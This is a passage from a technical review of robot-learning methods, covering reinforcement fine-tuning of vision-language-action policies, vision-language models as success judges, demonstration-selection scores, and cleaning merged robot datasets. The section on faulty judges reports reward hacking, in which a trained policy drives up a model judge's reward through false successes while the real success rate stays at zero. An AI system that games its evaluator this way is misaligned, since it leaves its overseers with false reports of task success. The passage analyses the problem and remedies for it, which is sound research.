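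RECAP had much higher throughput than either alternative. But the comparison covers one task, and the alternatives started from a model pretrained without advantage labels. Some of the difference may therefore come from RECAP's pretraining rather than from how it used the T-shirt data.

### Removing one bad habit

In another test, the researchers tried to remove a specific error. They laid an orange T-shirt flat on the table in a position from which the policy trained on demonstrations often folded it wrongly. An attempt counted as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up within 200 seconds. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

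This is an impressive result, given that people only applied a stricter rule when labelling the attempts and never told the policy what a collar is. However, the labels may not fully explain it. Amin and colleagues write that the policy learned entirely from attempts the robot made by itself, but an appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 episodes with corrections for this test, alongside about 1,000 such attempts. The test also used a single shirt in a fixed starting position, so it doesn't show how well the policy can apply what it learned to other shirts.

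As with a quality score, the robot can learn from the label only what the labellers check. If their criteria don't cover how roughly the robot pulls the cloth, a rough fold and a gentle one both count as successes, and the penalty for each step favours whichever is faster.

Amin and colleagues list further limitations. People still have to label attempts, make corrections and reset the scene. The robot explores only through the randomness in its policy and through human corrections, so it may never try a much better method. The researchers didn't systematically test choices such as the threshold or the rule that corrections always count as positive. RECAP also learns in large batches, not continuously while the robot works. The researchers tested each policy in the setting where it had practised, so the results provide little evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

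### When a person rescues the attempt

A success label becomes ambiguous if a person took over partway through. Suppose a robot jams a zip, a person frees the zip, and the attempt succeeds 100 steps later. A value function trained on the whole episode would assign the jam a return of −100, although the robot alone would probably have failed. The jam would then seem less serious than it was.

Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* with a method called HABC, which applies the outcome label only to the policy's actions after the last human intervention. In the earlier charger example, the label would cover only the final 140 actions, after the person had handed back control. The 200 actions before the takeover would get no outcome label, while the person's 60 corrective actions would still serve as a demonstration.

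HABC also splits the value function in two. One part estimates the probability *p* that the attempt will succeed, using both successes and failures. The other estimates how many steps remain, using only successes. Each action from a successful rollout then gets a weight of

1 + tanh((1 − *p*) × *A*ᵥ + *p* × *A*ₑ),

where *A*ᵥ is the change in the log-odds of success over one step and *A*ₑ is the advantage in steps. The function tanh keeps the weight between 0 and 2. When success is doubtful, the weight depends mostly on whether the action made success more likely. When success is nearly certain, it depends mostly on speed.

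For example, suppose *p* is 0.9 and doesn't change. If the robot wastes a step, *A*ₑ is −1 and the weight is 1 + tanh(−0.9) = 0.28. If one step brings the predicted finish two steps closer, *A*ₑ is +1 and the weight is 1.72. Actions from failed rollouts get a weight of 0, so the policy never imitates them, but the failures still improve the estimate of *p*.

Fang and colleagues tested HABC on three tasks for a two-armed robot, starting from 200 demonstrations per task. Each round added 100 attempts, and a person took over in about half of those that would otherwise have failed. The table shows success rates over 50 trials.

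| Task | Demonstrations only | After three rounds | Best checkpoint after more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a pouch and zip it | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Open a paper bag and put a bottle in it | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Put three items in a bag and pull the drawstring | 12% | 22% | 38% |

The gains are large, but the last column reports the best of several checkpoints, which tends to exaggerate performance, and the other methods in the study did not get the extra rounds. With equal practice, HABC still did best on all three tasks. Adding the estimate of remaining steps also shortened successful attempts on every task, by an average of 32 to 162 action steps.

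The study doesn't establish whether HABC is better than RECAP, because its "Imit-Recap" baseline discards actions below a threshold, keeping only about a fifth to a quarter of them, whereas RECAP keeps and labels them all. No experiment changed only the rule about interventions, so the benefit of that rule is also uncertain. The rule makes sense as a precaution, since the log already records who was in control.

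### Discarding the failures

*Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents Hi-ORS, a simpler method that uses no value function. It discards every failed attempt and imitates the successful ones, keeping a human correction only if the attempt then succeeds. The researchers argue that value estimates are unreliable when a policy outputs long chunks of actions, because there are so many possible chunks to evaluate. This objection applies less to RECAP, whose value function evaluates the scene, not each possible chunk.

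| Data | RECAP | HABC | Hi-ORS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | Keep, with a label on each action | Use only to estimate the chance of success | Discard |
| Fumble in a successful attempt | Usually label "negative" | Give less weight | Imitate |
| Human correction | Label "positive" | Imitate; in later rounds, weight like other actions | Imitate if the attempt succeeds |

Hi-ORS improved on plain imitation by an average of 23.3 percentage points across three real tasks. On the hardest, inserting a thin bottle of moisturiser into a base, it reached an 80% success rate after an hour and a half of training. Without human corrections its success rate was 0%, probably because the robot almost never succeeded by itself and so had nothing to learn from. These figures come from only 10 trials each.

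Discarding failures wastes most of the data when successes are rare. At the 12% success rate in HABC's drawstring task, 100 attempts would leave only 12 to train on. Hi-ORS also filters out moments when the robot barely moves, but otherwise gives a fumble in a successful attempt the same weight as a good grasp. Its advantage is simplicity, which may be enough for a short task with an operator at hand.

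### Models that judge success

All three methods rely on people to label the attempts. A vision-language model could do this by watching the video and comparing it with the instruction. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 robot episodes whose scores people had checked. Each model rated progress from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect completion). The table shows, for some of the models, the average difference between the model's score and the correct one.

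| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 |

The researchers trained their own model, RoboReward 8B, on 45,000 scored episodes. Most public robot recordings show successes, so they had to create examples of failure. They cut some videos short and paired others with an instruction that the robot hadn't followed. For instance, they relabeled a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot as a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf. Without these examples, the average error of a smaller version of the model rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

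Errors differed widely between settings. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one group of recordings and 1.37 on another, and even RoboReward 8B was off by 1.39 points on recordings from one two-armed robot. A developer therefore can't assume that a good overall score applies to their own robot and cameras. The general-purpose models date from 2025, and newer versions may do better.

Lee and colleagues then used three sources of reward to train the same policy on a real robot arm, with 20 trials per result.

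| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

A better judge led to a better policy, and in a separate simulation the judge's accuracy correlated strongly with the final success rate (*r* = 0.83). But the person's labels still produced the best results, with five more successes than RoboReward 8B's on the first task and two more on the second. The person gave only a yes or no, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. Finer scores had helped in simulation, so this difference probably doesn't explain the person's lead.

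### How a policy exploits a faulty judge

In reinforcement learning, scores that are too high are usually more dangerous than scores that are too low, but an average error treats them alike. If the judge misses a success, the policy loses one good example, but if it accepts a failure, training makes that failure more common, and the judge then accepts it more often. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

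In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, with a vision-language model as the only source of reward. The reward rose during training, but the true success rate stayed at zero. The model tended to signal success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object.

On a second task, placing a can in a bin, the judge accepted every true success and 26.1% of the video clips in which the task wasn't finished. Suppose the same rates apply to whole attempts and a policy places the can correctly in 10 of 100. The judge would accept those 10 and about 23 failures, so 70% of the attempts it accepted would be failures. A value function trained on these labels would extend the error by assigning high values to the moments leading up to a false success.

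The researchers' remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the judge unchanged and rewrites its instructions. A second model looks at a few demonstrations and at the judge's errors, then proposes a more precise description of success, such as a mug being "fully under the coffee machine". The program keeps a new description if it raises

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted.

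The small factor of 0.01 makes avoiding false successes the priority. For the can, the original instruction scored 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. The best rewritten instruction rejected every unfinished clip and accepted 68.8% of the finished ones, for a score of 1.007. An instruction that always led to "no" would score almost as high, at 1.000, but would teach the robot nothing. The search sometimes gets stuck on such an instruction, so the researchers run it several times and keep the best result.

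With the rewritten instructions, policies learned better on both simulated and real robots. When a real robot was trained to put a lid on a pot, its policy did about as well as one trained with a hand-written test of success. After around 100 attempts, its success rate was 20 percentage points higher than that of a policy trained with the original instruction.

The false-positive rate of zero is limited evidence of reliability, because it was measured on the same three demonstrations that the program used to choose the instruction. Those demonstrations all ended in success, so their unfinished clips don't show the strange failures a policy may produce during training. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that an instruction may stop working if the camera view or lighting changes. Some instructions are hard for people to check, such as one that described a blue stick as red, apparently because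 the judge perceived it that way.

Lu and colleagues found a similar problem on a real robot. When they replaced their human labeller with a learned classifier, success on the moisturiser task fell from 80% to 60%. They attribute the drop to the classifier reporting false successes while the robot was recovering from errors. Each result comes from 10 trials, so the difference is only two attempts.

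Developers can also combine a model's judgments with human review. In the example of the can, a person who reviewed only the attempts that the original judge accepted would watch about 33 of the 100 videos, and could remove all 23 false successes while keeping all 10 real ones. The rewritten instruction would avoid that review but lose about three of the ten real successes, so the original, more lenient judge is the better choice when someone is available to check its answers.

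## Choosing which demonstrations to keep

Even if all 300 demonstrations of a task succeed, some will help the policy more than others. A developer can keep the weaker ones and label them, as π0.7's developers did. Many researchers instead score every demonstration and train only on the highest-scoring ones. Computing the scores can take anywhere from seconds, for a simple calculation, to more than a day.

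### Three aims

CuraEval, Xu and colleagues' comparison of selection methods, separates three aims that are easy to confuse. The table shows how they apply to the result mentioned earlier for the shortest 150 of 300 demonstrations.

| Aim | Comparison needed | Result for the shortest 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose better data than chance would | A random subset of the same size | Achieved, 76.5% success against 70.7% |
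| Do better than training on everything | All 300 demonstrations | Not achieved, 76.5% against 79.7% |
| Do as well with less data | All 300, with an acceptable loss fixed in advance | Depends on whether a loss of 3.2 points is acceptable |

For the third aim, finding no significant loss isn't enough, because a test with few attempts would show no significant difference between most pairs of policies. Using less data doesn't necessarily save training time either. Xu and colleagues used the same number of training steps for every policy on a given task, so a policy with fewer demonstrations was trained on each one more often.

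A developer who already owns 300 demonstrations mostly cares about the second aim. The first matters more to someone who can only use 150.

### Length and smoothness

Skilled operators tend to finish quickly and move smoothly. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) proposed a spectral score based on smoothness. It splits the path of the robot's hand into slow and fast oscillations and adds up the squares of their strengths. The researchers interpret a high total, *W*, as a sign of shaky movement. Scoring a dataset takes about 10 seconds, compared with five or six hours for two more elaborate methods.

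Xu and colleagues showed that *W* doesn't measure smoothness. By a standard theorem about such sums,

*W* = *T*² × mean squared position,

where *T* is the number of recorded positions. The order of the positions makes no difference. A hand that moves steadily through positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a mean squared position of 7.5, so *W* = 16 × 7.5 = 120. A hand that jumps from 1 to 4, back to 2 and on to 3 also gets 120. Following the steady path at half the speed, with two recordings at each position, raises *W* to 480.

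The mean squared position varied little between demonstrations of the same task, so *W* depended almost entirely on *T*. On "square", a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, the rank correlation between *W* and episode length was 0.999. Selecting by either measure gave the same 150 demonstrations, so a developer could sort the files by duration instead.

Sorting by duration can still be useful, especially with beginners' data. When Sojib and colleagues dropped the worst-scoring half of a set of demonstrations recorded by non-experts, success rose from 31% to 86% on one simulated task and from 44% to 79% on another. They also asked five older adults to teach a real robot to open a microwave. The VLA π0.5 succeeded 15% of the time on average when fine-tuned on each person's full set of demonstrations, and 38% of the time when fine-tuned on only the best-scoring 60%. The policy tests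 didn't include random subsets, but discarding data at random would be unlikely to produce gains this large.

Length also explains most of the apparent success of spectral arc length, a smoothness score based on changes in speed. In *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, Bassi (2026) measured how often the score ranked a skilled operator's demonstration above an unskilled operator's. Spectral arc length did so for 95.2% of pairs, and episode length alone for 95.7%. When the demonstrations were of similar length, the accuracy of spectral arc length fell to 63%, while that of average jerk, which measures how abruptly acceleration changes, rose from 58% to 90%. The similar-length comparison included only seven demonstrations by unskilled operators, but the pattern also appeared on a second task.

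Selecting demonstrations by smoothness can hurt performance when a dataset contains failures. Bassi tested a score that measures how far a path strays from a smoothed copy of itself. On a can-moving task, training on demonstrations selected with this score gave a success rate of 24%, compared with 36% for a random selection. In failed attempts, the hand often hovered with small movements that a smooth curve can follow closely, while successful attempts needed larger, more decisive movements.

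A faulty demonstration can also be smooth. In 40% of the simulated demonstrations in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026), the gripper opened too early and dropped the object. A smoothness score tended to rank these above the correct ones. Policies trained on demonstrations selected with this score succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 36% without selection, although the difference was within the variation between training runs. The success rate was 48% with a score that also accounted for where the arm went, and 63% when exactly the faulty demonstrations were removed.

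### Diversity and mutual information

A diversity score favours demonstrations that differ from the others. One version measures how much the variety of the whole dataset falls when one demonstration is left out. A near-copy of another demonstration scores close to zero, as it should. But a poor demonstration can also score well, because an operator who wanders around the table before finding the cup adds variety too.

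Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, try to reward useful variety only. Their method, DemInf, estimates how much each demonstration contributes to the mutual information between situations *S* and actions *A*:

*I*(*S*; *A*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *S*).

*H*(*A*) measures, in bits, how varied the actions are overall, and *H*(*A* | *S*) measures how varied they still are once the situation is known. Suppose a cup is equally likely to be on the left or the right.

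| Operator's habit | *H*(*A*) | *H*(*A* &#124; *S*) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches towards the cup | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always reaches left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks a side at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Real images and movements don't fall into two categories, so DemInf compresses them with neural networks, estimates each moment's contribution from the most similar moments in the data, and averages these estimates over the episode. Hejna and colleagues discard whole episodes rather than single moments because the exact time a gripper closes is hard to predict, so a filter on single moments might remove the grasps.

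On the simulated can task, training on demonstrations selected by DemInf did over 10% better than training on all of them. The researchers also tested DemInf on two real tasks for which operators had deliberately made half the demonstrations bad. On both tasks, training on the half DemInf chose worked better than training on a random half. On one of them, putting a pen in a cup, training on all the demonstrations did slightly better than either, but with only 15 trials per policy, that difference may be due to chance.

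Papers on selection often report how well a score detects bad demonstrations, but better detection doesn't guarantee a better policy. In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026), the score that best detected faulty demonstrations led to 13.3% success, while a weaker detector led to 90.0%. The 90.0% is puzzling because only 16 of the 80 demonstrations were sound and every selection kept 60, so at least 44 of those kept were faulty. The paper doesn't explain how a policy trained on them could do so well. Its advice to judge a score by the resulting policy is still good.

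### Deriving an influence score

The scores described so far do not depend on the policy. An influence score estimates, without retraining, how the trained policy would change if a particular demonstration were removed. In the earlier shirt example, 60 good grasps were 1 centimetre from the edge of the cloth and 40 poor ones were 6 centimetres from it, so a regression model with a single weight θ learns the average distance, θ = 3. The loss for a demonstration with distance *a* is ½(θ − *a*)².

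1. **Find each demonstration's slope.** The slope of the loss is θ − *a*, which is 2 for a good demonstration and −3 for a poor one. At the end of training, the slopes cancel out, since 60 × 2 + 40 × (−3) = 0.
2. **Remove one demonstration.** The remaining slopes no longer cancel, so θ has to move. The distance is approximately the removed slope divided by *nH*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations and *H* is the curvature, or how quickly the average slope changes with θ. Here *n* = 100 and *H* = 1. Removing a poor demonstration therefore changes θ by −0.03, to 2.97, which agrees with retraining to two decimal places.
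3. **Choose a result to improve.** Suppose a separate validation demonstration has a distance of 1 centimetre. Its loss also has a slope of 2 at θ = 3.
4. **Multiply.** Removing a poor demonstration changes the validation loss by about 2 × (−0.03) = −0.06. Removing a good one changes it by about +0.04.

A real policy has millions or billions of weights, so each slope becomes a gradient, a list with one slope per weight. The general formula is

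change in *f* after removing demonstration *i* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇ℓᵢ,

where *f* is the chosen result, ℓᵢ is the demonstration's loss and ∇ marks a gradient. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

The estimate gets less accurate as more demonstrations are removed. Adding up the estimated effects of removing all 40 poor ones gives a change of −1.2 centimetres, which would leave θ at 1.8 centimetres, but retraining on the 60 good ones gives 1 centimetre. The ranking is still correct, which is often enough for choosing data.

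### How CUPID uses rollouts

A developer wants to improve the success rate, but success depends on the physical world, so there is no formula from which to calculate its gradient. The method in *CUPID* estimates the gradient from rollouts. Its developers trained a policy on the available demonstrations, ran it 100 times in simulation or 25 times on a real robot, and gave each rollout an outcome *R* of +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in a rollout, the influence formula estimates how much each demonstration raised or lowered the probability of that action. A demonstration's score is

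the average over all rollouts of *R* × (its total influence on the actions in that rollout).

Suppose the policy succeeds in 10 of 25 rollouts. One demonstration has a total influence of +3 on each success and −2 on each failure, in arbitrary units. Its score is (10 × 3 − 15 × (−2))/25 = 2.4. A demonstration with the opposite influences scores −2.4, and the developer would remove it first. The same calculation can rank new demonstrations to add.

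CUPID can learn from failures alone, as it did on the box-tucking task. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid a recycling bin under a shelf, and the rest picked it up and repositioned it first. The researchers then shifted the weight in the bin so that sliding became unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. CUPID traced these failures to the sliding demonstrations, and the new policies succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. DemInf rated the repositioning demonstrations as lower quality because their movements varied more, and policies trained on its selection still slid the bin. The comparison isn't quite even, because CUPID used rollouts with the altered bin and DemInf didn't.

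On a second real task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf without dropping another book stacked on top. The original policy had partly learned to choose its movement by the background colour, a case of shortcut learning. CUPID raised success from 44% to 84%. It also raised success at tying a rope around a cleat by an average of 38 percentage points. Each result comes from only 25 trials, but gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

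In simulation, the benefit depended on the task. For "transport", a difficult two-arm task, a variant of CUPID that also used a quality score needed less than a third of the 300 demonstrations to beat the published policy. An easy lifting task needed only about 15% of the data. On the "square" task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

Calculating the scores takes about as much computation as training a policy. To make this feasible, the developers compress each gradient to 4,000 numbers and approximate *H*. They found that data chosen with a small policy improved the fine-tuning of π0, so a developer could calculate influence scores with a small policy instead of a large VLA.

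### How QoQ uses validation examples

*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) presents QoQ, which doesn't require rollouts. A developer first chooses a few validation demonstrations that show the desired behaviour, usually 10 in the paper's tests. QoQ calculates a gradient for each moment in the training and validation data, and scales all the gradients to the same length. QoQ leaves out *H*. Two gradients match well if they point in the same direction, so training on one moment should also reduce the error on the other.

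Each training moment gets the score of its best match among the validation moments, and a demonstration's score is the average over its moments. Suppose a moment of grasping scores 0.9, 0.1 and −0.2 against three validation moments. It gets a score of 0.9, whereas averaging the three would give 0.27. Lee and colleagues prefer the best match because a validation example of reaching doesn't show whether a grasp is good.

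| Test | Training data | QoQ | Best other selection method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can, simulated | 100 successes and 100 failures | 99.2% | 76.0% |
| Grasp a banana, real robot | 60 successes and 40 failures | 86.7% | 56.7% |

These gains are large, but QoQ mainly had to remove failures, and the researchers had it keep as many demonstrations as there were successes. A developer with success labels could have discarded the failures without QoQ. The researchers also didn't compare QoQ's selections with random subsets of the same size.

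A third test comes closer to choosing among good demonstrations. The robot had to pick up and place a banana, and the training data contained 80 demonstrations with other objects, none of them labelled as failures. The robot succeeded 93.3% of the time when trained on the half that QoQ ranked highest, well above its success rate when trained on all 80.

In *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026) independently tested QoQ on the similar problem of choosing which recordings of other tasks to add to a few demonstrations of the target task. In one setting, the success rate was 29.8% with QoQ, 30.9% with random selection and 30.4% with all the recordings added. QoQ beat random selection in only two of five settings, by 0.4 and 2.8 percentage points.

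The researchers' own method, PICKER, favours recordings on which the pretrained policy makes the same kind of error as on the target demonstrations. It needs no training before selection and reached 35.3%, compared with 29.8% for QoQ in the same setting. But in a separate test that allowed 450 added recordings per task, it was only half a point ahead of random selection.

### What CuraEval found

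Xu and colleagues compared many of these scores under the same conditions. Each of the three simulated tasks had 300 successful demonstrations, and the researchers kept 25%, 50% or 75% of them. The main study, published in October 2026, consisted of 267 training runs and 44,100 evaluation episodes. The table shows success rates on the square task for policies that generate actions by diffusion. Training on all 300 demonstrations gave 79.7%.

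| Selection method | 75 kept | 150 kept | 225 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.5% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| Shortest episodes | 63.0% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| Lowest spectral score *W* | 66.0% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Lowest jerk | Not tested | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| CUPID | 62.8% | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Diversity (geometric entropy) | 41.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

Selecting 150 demonstrations by length or jerk was significantly better than selecting them at random. So was selecting 225 by a version of the spectral score that uses speed instead of position, which reached 82.4%. No selection significantly beat training on all the demonstrations. These tests correct for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, 28 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 1.4 false discoveries even if no method worked.

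The results still don't rule out a useful improvement. For CUPID with 225 demonstrations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference from training on the full data runs from a loss of 1.5 percentage points to a gain of 6.1.

When only 75 demonstrations were kept, choosing them by the diversity score gave a success rate of 41.7%, far below that of a random subset. Xu and colleagues drew two more random subsets to check that the first wasn't unusually good, and the three gave success rates between 59.8% and 62.5%. Of the 75 demonstrations chosen by the diversity score, 51 came from the least skilled operators and only 2 from the most skilled. Operator skill doesn't explain everything, though, because two selections made using another diversity score contained the same number of demonstrations from each skill group, but the resulting policies succeeded 47% and 58% of the time.

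### A gain that disappeared

The apparent benefit of training on only the shortest 225 demonstrations disappeared when Xu and colleagues changed their test protocol. They had first tested several checkpoints from each training run in 50 episodes each and reported the best result. By that measure, the selection raised success on the square task from 76.7% with the full dataset to 86.7%. They then tested only the final checkpoint from the same three training runs per condition, in 200 episodes, with the same random seed for every policy. Success was now 80.5% with the full dataset and 79.5% with the selection. For a second type of policy, the selection's effect changed from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 1 point.

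Reporting the best checkpoint's score overstates the success rate, because the highest score is partly luck. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80% and each gets 50 independent episodes, the best will score about 88% on average. This happens with both selected and full data, but it makes the comparison between them less reliable. Xu and colleagues changed three parts of the protocol at once, so they can't say which one caused the reversal. The new results don't show that selection did harm either, because the confidence intervals include gains as well as losses.

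### What CuraEval leaves open

CuraEval was an exploratory study that revised its protocol and added training runs after early results came in. The policies received exact object positions instead of camera images, and the study included no real robots or VLAs. The diversity scores were simplified adaptations of published methods, so their poor results may not apply to the original methods.

CuraEval also gave CUPID little opportunity to repeat its largest gains. Two of the three real-robot datasets in *CUPID* contained an unreliable strategy or a misleading background, whereas CuraEval's demonstrations differed mainly in skill. Demonstrations of the third task, which involved a rope, also differed in quality, and CUPID still helped there. *CUPID* suggests that selection may help most on complex tasks that need precision, but it also reports that the square task needed nearly all its data.

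A more general concern is that CUPID's scores can vary between separately trained policies. Xu and colleagues calculated the scores with three such policies, using 36 GPU-hours in total, and the correlations between the resulting rankings were only 0.16 to 0.31. They averaged the three rankings, but a developer who used only one could select quite different demonstrations.

Neither CuraEval nor Jeong and colleagues' study shows whether QoQ can improve on a full set of successful demonstrations of the target task. CuraEval didn't test QoQ, and its data contained no failures of the kind QoQ had successfully removed. Jeong and colleagues' results are discouraging, but they concern recordings of other tasks.

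### A selection procedure with controls

A developer can test a selection method on their own data as follows.

1. **Choose the aim.** If the aim is to match full data, decide on the acceptable loss before training, for example 2 percentage points.
2. **Deal with known problems first.** Remove corrupted recordings and separate the failures with success labels, so that the score doesn't get credit for finding them.
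3. **Compare the score with episode length.** If the two rankings are nearly the same, use length, which costs nothing to calculate.
4. **Train the controls.** These are the full dataset, the shortest demonstrations and at least three random subsets, with the last two kinds matching the selection in size. With the selection itself, that makes six datasets. Three training runs on each make 18 runs, all with the same number of training steps.
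5. **Fix the evaluation in advance.** Test the final checkpoint of every run in the same starting scenes, and don't reuse rollouts that helped to calculate the scores. With 25 trials per policy, as in CUPID's real-robot tests, the margin of error on a difference can approach 28 percentage points, so only very large gains will show.
6. **Look at what the selection removed.** Count the discarded demonstrations by operator, object and strategy, and watch some of them. The score may have removed most of the crumpled shirts, as in the earlier example.
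7. **Keep everything unless the selection wins.** If it beats the random subsets but not the full dataset, the score has found better demonstrations, but the others are still useful for training.

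## Keeping a large mixed dataset consistent

CuraEval compared demonstrations of one simulated task at a time. To pretrain a general-purpose policy, developers combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own units, cameras and wording. Open X-Embodiment, released in 2023, pools more than 60 datasets with over 2 million episodes, according to *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024). DROID, from 2024, avoided some of these differences because its laboratories all used the same type of arm, but developers still face them when they combine DROID with older data. For example, Bridge V2 shows a smaller arm from an outside camera, while DROID also has views from the wrist.

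### What breaks, and how to find it

A mismatch between sources rarely stops the training program, so the fault may appear only in how the robot behaves.

| Inconsistency | Likely symptom in the trained model | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Units or coordinate frames | Moves much too far, or sideways instead of forwards | Add up the recorded movements and compare the total with the recorded hand positions |
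| Control rate | Moves too fast or too slowly | Compare typical hand speeds, in centimetres per second, across sources |
| Camera names | Confuses the wrist view with the view from above | Look at a few images stored under each camera name |
| Camera calibration | Misses objects by a similar distance each time | Draw the recorded hand position on the image and see whether it lands on the gripper |
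| Clock offset | Closes the gripper too early or too late | Compare when the joints start moving with when the images do |
| Different words for one task | Follows one laboratory's wording but not another's | List all the instructions and compare those whose videos show the same task |

If one dataset records a 5-centimetre movement as 0.05 metres and another as 50 millimetres, the same physical mistake produces a squared error a million times larger in the second dataset, so training would mostly fit that one. *PDRVLA* (2026) converted positions to metres and rotated the axes so that *x* always points forwards, *y* left and *z* up. It also merged different names for the same arm, such as "panda" and "franka_panda", and recorded the type of gripper separately.

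When actions are changes in position, their size depends on the control rate. A hand moving at 10 centimetres per second covers 2 centimetres per step at 5 steps a second, but 2 millimetres at 50. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) multiplies each change by the recording rate, which gives 10 centimetres per second in both cases. The rate also determines how much time an action chunk covers. A chunk of 50 actions lasts one second on most of π0.7's robots but 2.5 seconds on its UR5e arms. *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) describes chunks aligned by time instead.

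Calibration means measuring a camera's position, direction and lens. It matters most when actions are relative to the camera, as they are in both the human and robot recordings in *ACE-Ego-0*. If the recorded direction is wrong by 2 degrees, a point 1 metre away appears 3.5 centimetres from its true position.

Developers can also label a difference instead of removing it, though only if somebody has noticed it. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on both joint angles and hand positions, with a word in the prompt to identify which format the actions use.

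### A camera that is 100 milliseconds late

Suppose two sites record equal numbers of demonstrations in which an arm moves towards a cup at 0.5 metres per second and closes its gripper on arrival. At the first site the clocks agree. At the second, every image is time-stamped 100 milliseconds too late, so images taken during the movement show the gripper 5 centimetres (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 metres) behind its recorded position.

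In the second site's data, the image paired with "close" shows the gripper still 5 centimetres from the cup. The first site's data pairs the same view with "keep moving". A model that relied on the image would give "close" a probability of about one half at that point, and the gripper would often close before reaching the cup. The joint readings are correct at both sites, but they don't show where the cup is. The delay at each site is constant, so each site's data could look fine when checked alone.

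To find the offset, an engineer can look at moments when the arm starts from rest. If the joints start moving at 2.00 seconds and the first image to show movement is stamped 2.10, the image's time stamp is probably late. Images taken 30 times a second are 33 milliseconds apart, so one start gives only a rough estimate, but averaging over a hundred starts gives a more precise one. The engineer can then subtract the offset, here 100 milliseconds, from the second site's image times.

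A single correction won't work if the camera drops images during an episode, because the offset between images and joint readings then changes. Ai and colleagues also train π0.7 with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds to represent the time the model takes to compute its next actions. These delays don't correct images stored with the wrong joint readings.

### Cleaning 481 community datasets

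In *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) trained a small VLA on recordings that people had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They chose 481 datasets based on robot type, number of episodes, quality and frame coverage. These held 22,900 episodes and 10.6 million frames. (One caption in the paper gives about 10 million episodes, but this must mean frames.) The average episode has about 460 frames, or 15 seconds if recorded at 30 frames a second.

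Many instructions were useless. Some datasets had the placeholder "task desc", others had a single word such as "Hold" or "Up", and some had nothing. For each dataset, the researchers gave a vision-language model sample frames and the original text, and asked for a short sentence describing the action. This takes little work, but if a dataset contains both folding and unfolding, a single sentence will be wrong for part of it, so a person should compare some of the new instructions with the videos.

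The instructions don't all need the same wording, since the robot's users will vary theirs too. A phrase that only one laboratory uses is a greater danger, because the model can learn to identify the laboratory from it, which is another case of shortcut learning.

Camera names were also unreliable. The name "images.laptop" could mean a view from above, the side or the wrist. The researchers assigned each camera by hand to a standard position, in the order top, wrist, side, and dropped any additional views. They report that inconsistent names had harmed pretraining, but don't say by how much.

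Pretraining on the cleaned data raised average success on three real tasks from 51.7% to 78.3%. Stacking improved from 40% to 90% and sorting from 35% to 70%, while picking and placing fell from 80% to 75%. The baseline model had no robot pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the cleaning. Measuring that would require another model pretrained on the same recordings without the repairs.

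### Six collections in one format

A larger example is UniACT, the dataset behind *ABot-M0* (AMAP CV Lab, 2026). It merges six public collections, including Open X-Embodiment, and contains more than 6 million episodes and 9,500 hours of data from over 20 types of robot. *ABot-M0* converts every action to a change in the hand's position and rotation, and uses the same two-arm format for both one-armed and two-armed robots.

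They discarded about 16% of the original episodes, including those with empty or garbled instructions, sudden jumps, or wrist cameras that couldn't see the work. They repaired others, for example by translating instructions from French, Spanish and Chinese, and by adding missing instructions for the steps of long tasks.

They also discarded recordings that didn't specify how their numbers described rotation. Three numbers might describe successive turns around three axes or a single turn around a tilted axis. The two formats nearly agree for small rotations, so a wrong guess could go unnoticed until the robot turned its wrist a long way.

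The dataset is less varied than its episode count suggests. Of the more than 7 million original episodes, 4.4 million came from one of the six sources, OXE-AugE, which consists of synthetic variations on Open X-Embodiment recordings. *ABot-M0* lists visual artifacts and unrealistic physics among OXE-AugE's weaknesses.

### How much of each source to use

The simplest way to set each source's share of training is by size, so that every recorded moment counts equally. Developers can also adjust the shares by hand. UniACT's developers sampled less from the AgiBot-Beta collection because its million or more episodes all come from one type of robot. Size is generally a poor guide to variety, which also affects performance. When Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of their robot data with the most diverse tasks, π0.7 did much worse on unfamiliar short tasks than when they removed a random fifth.

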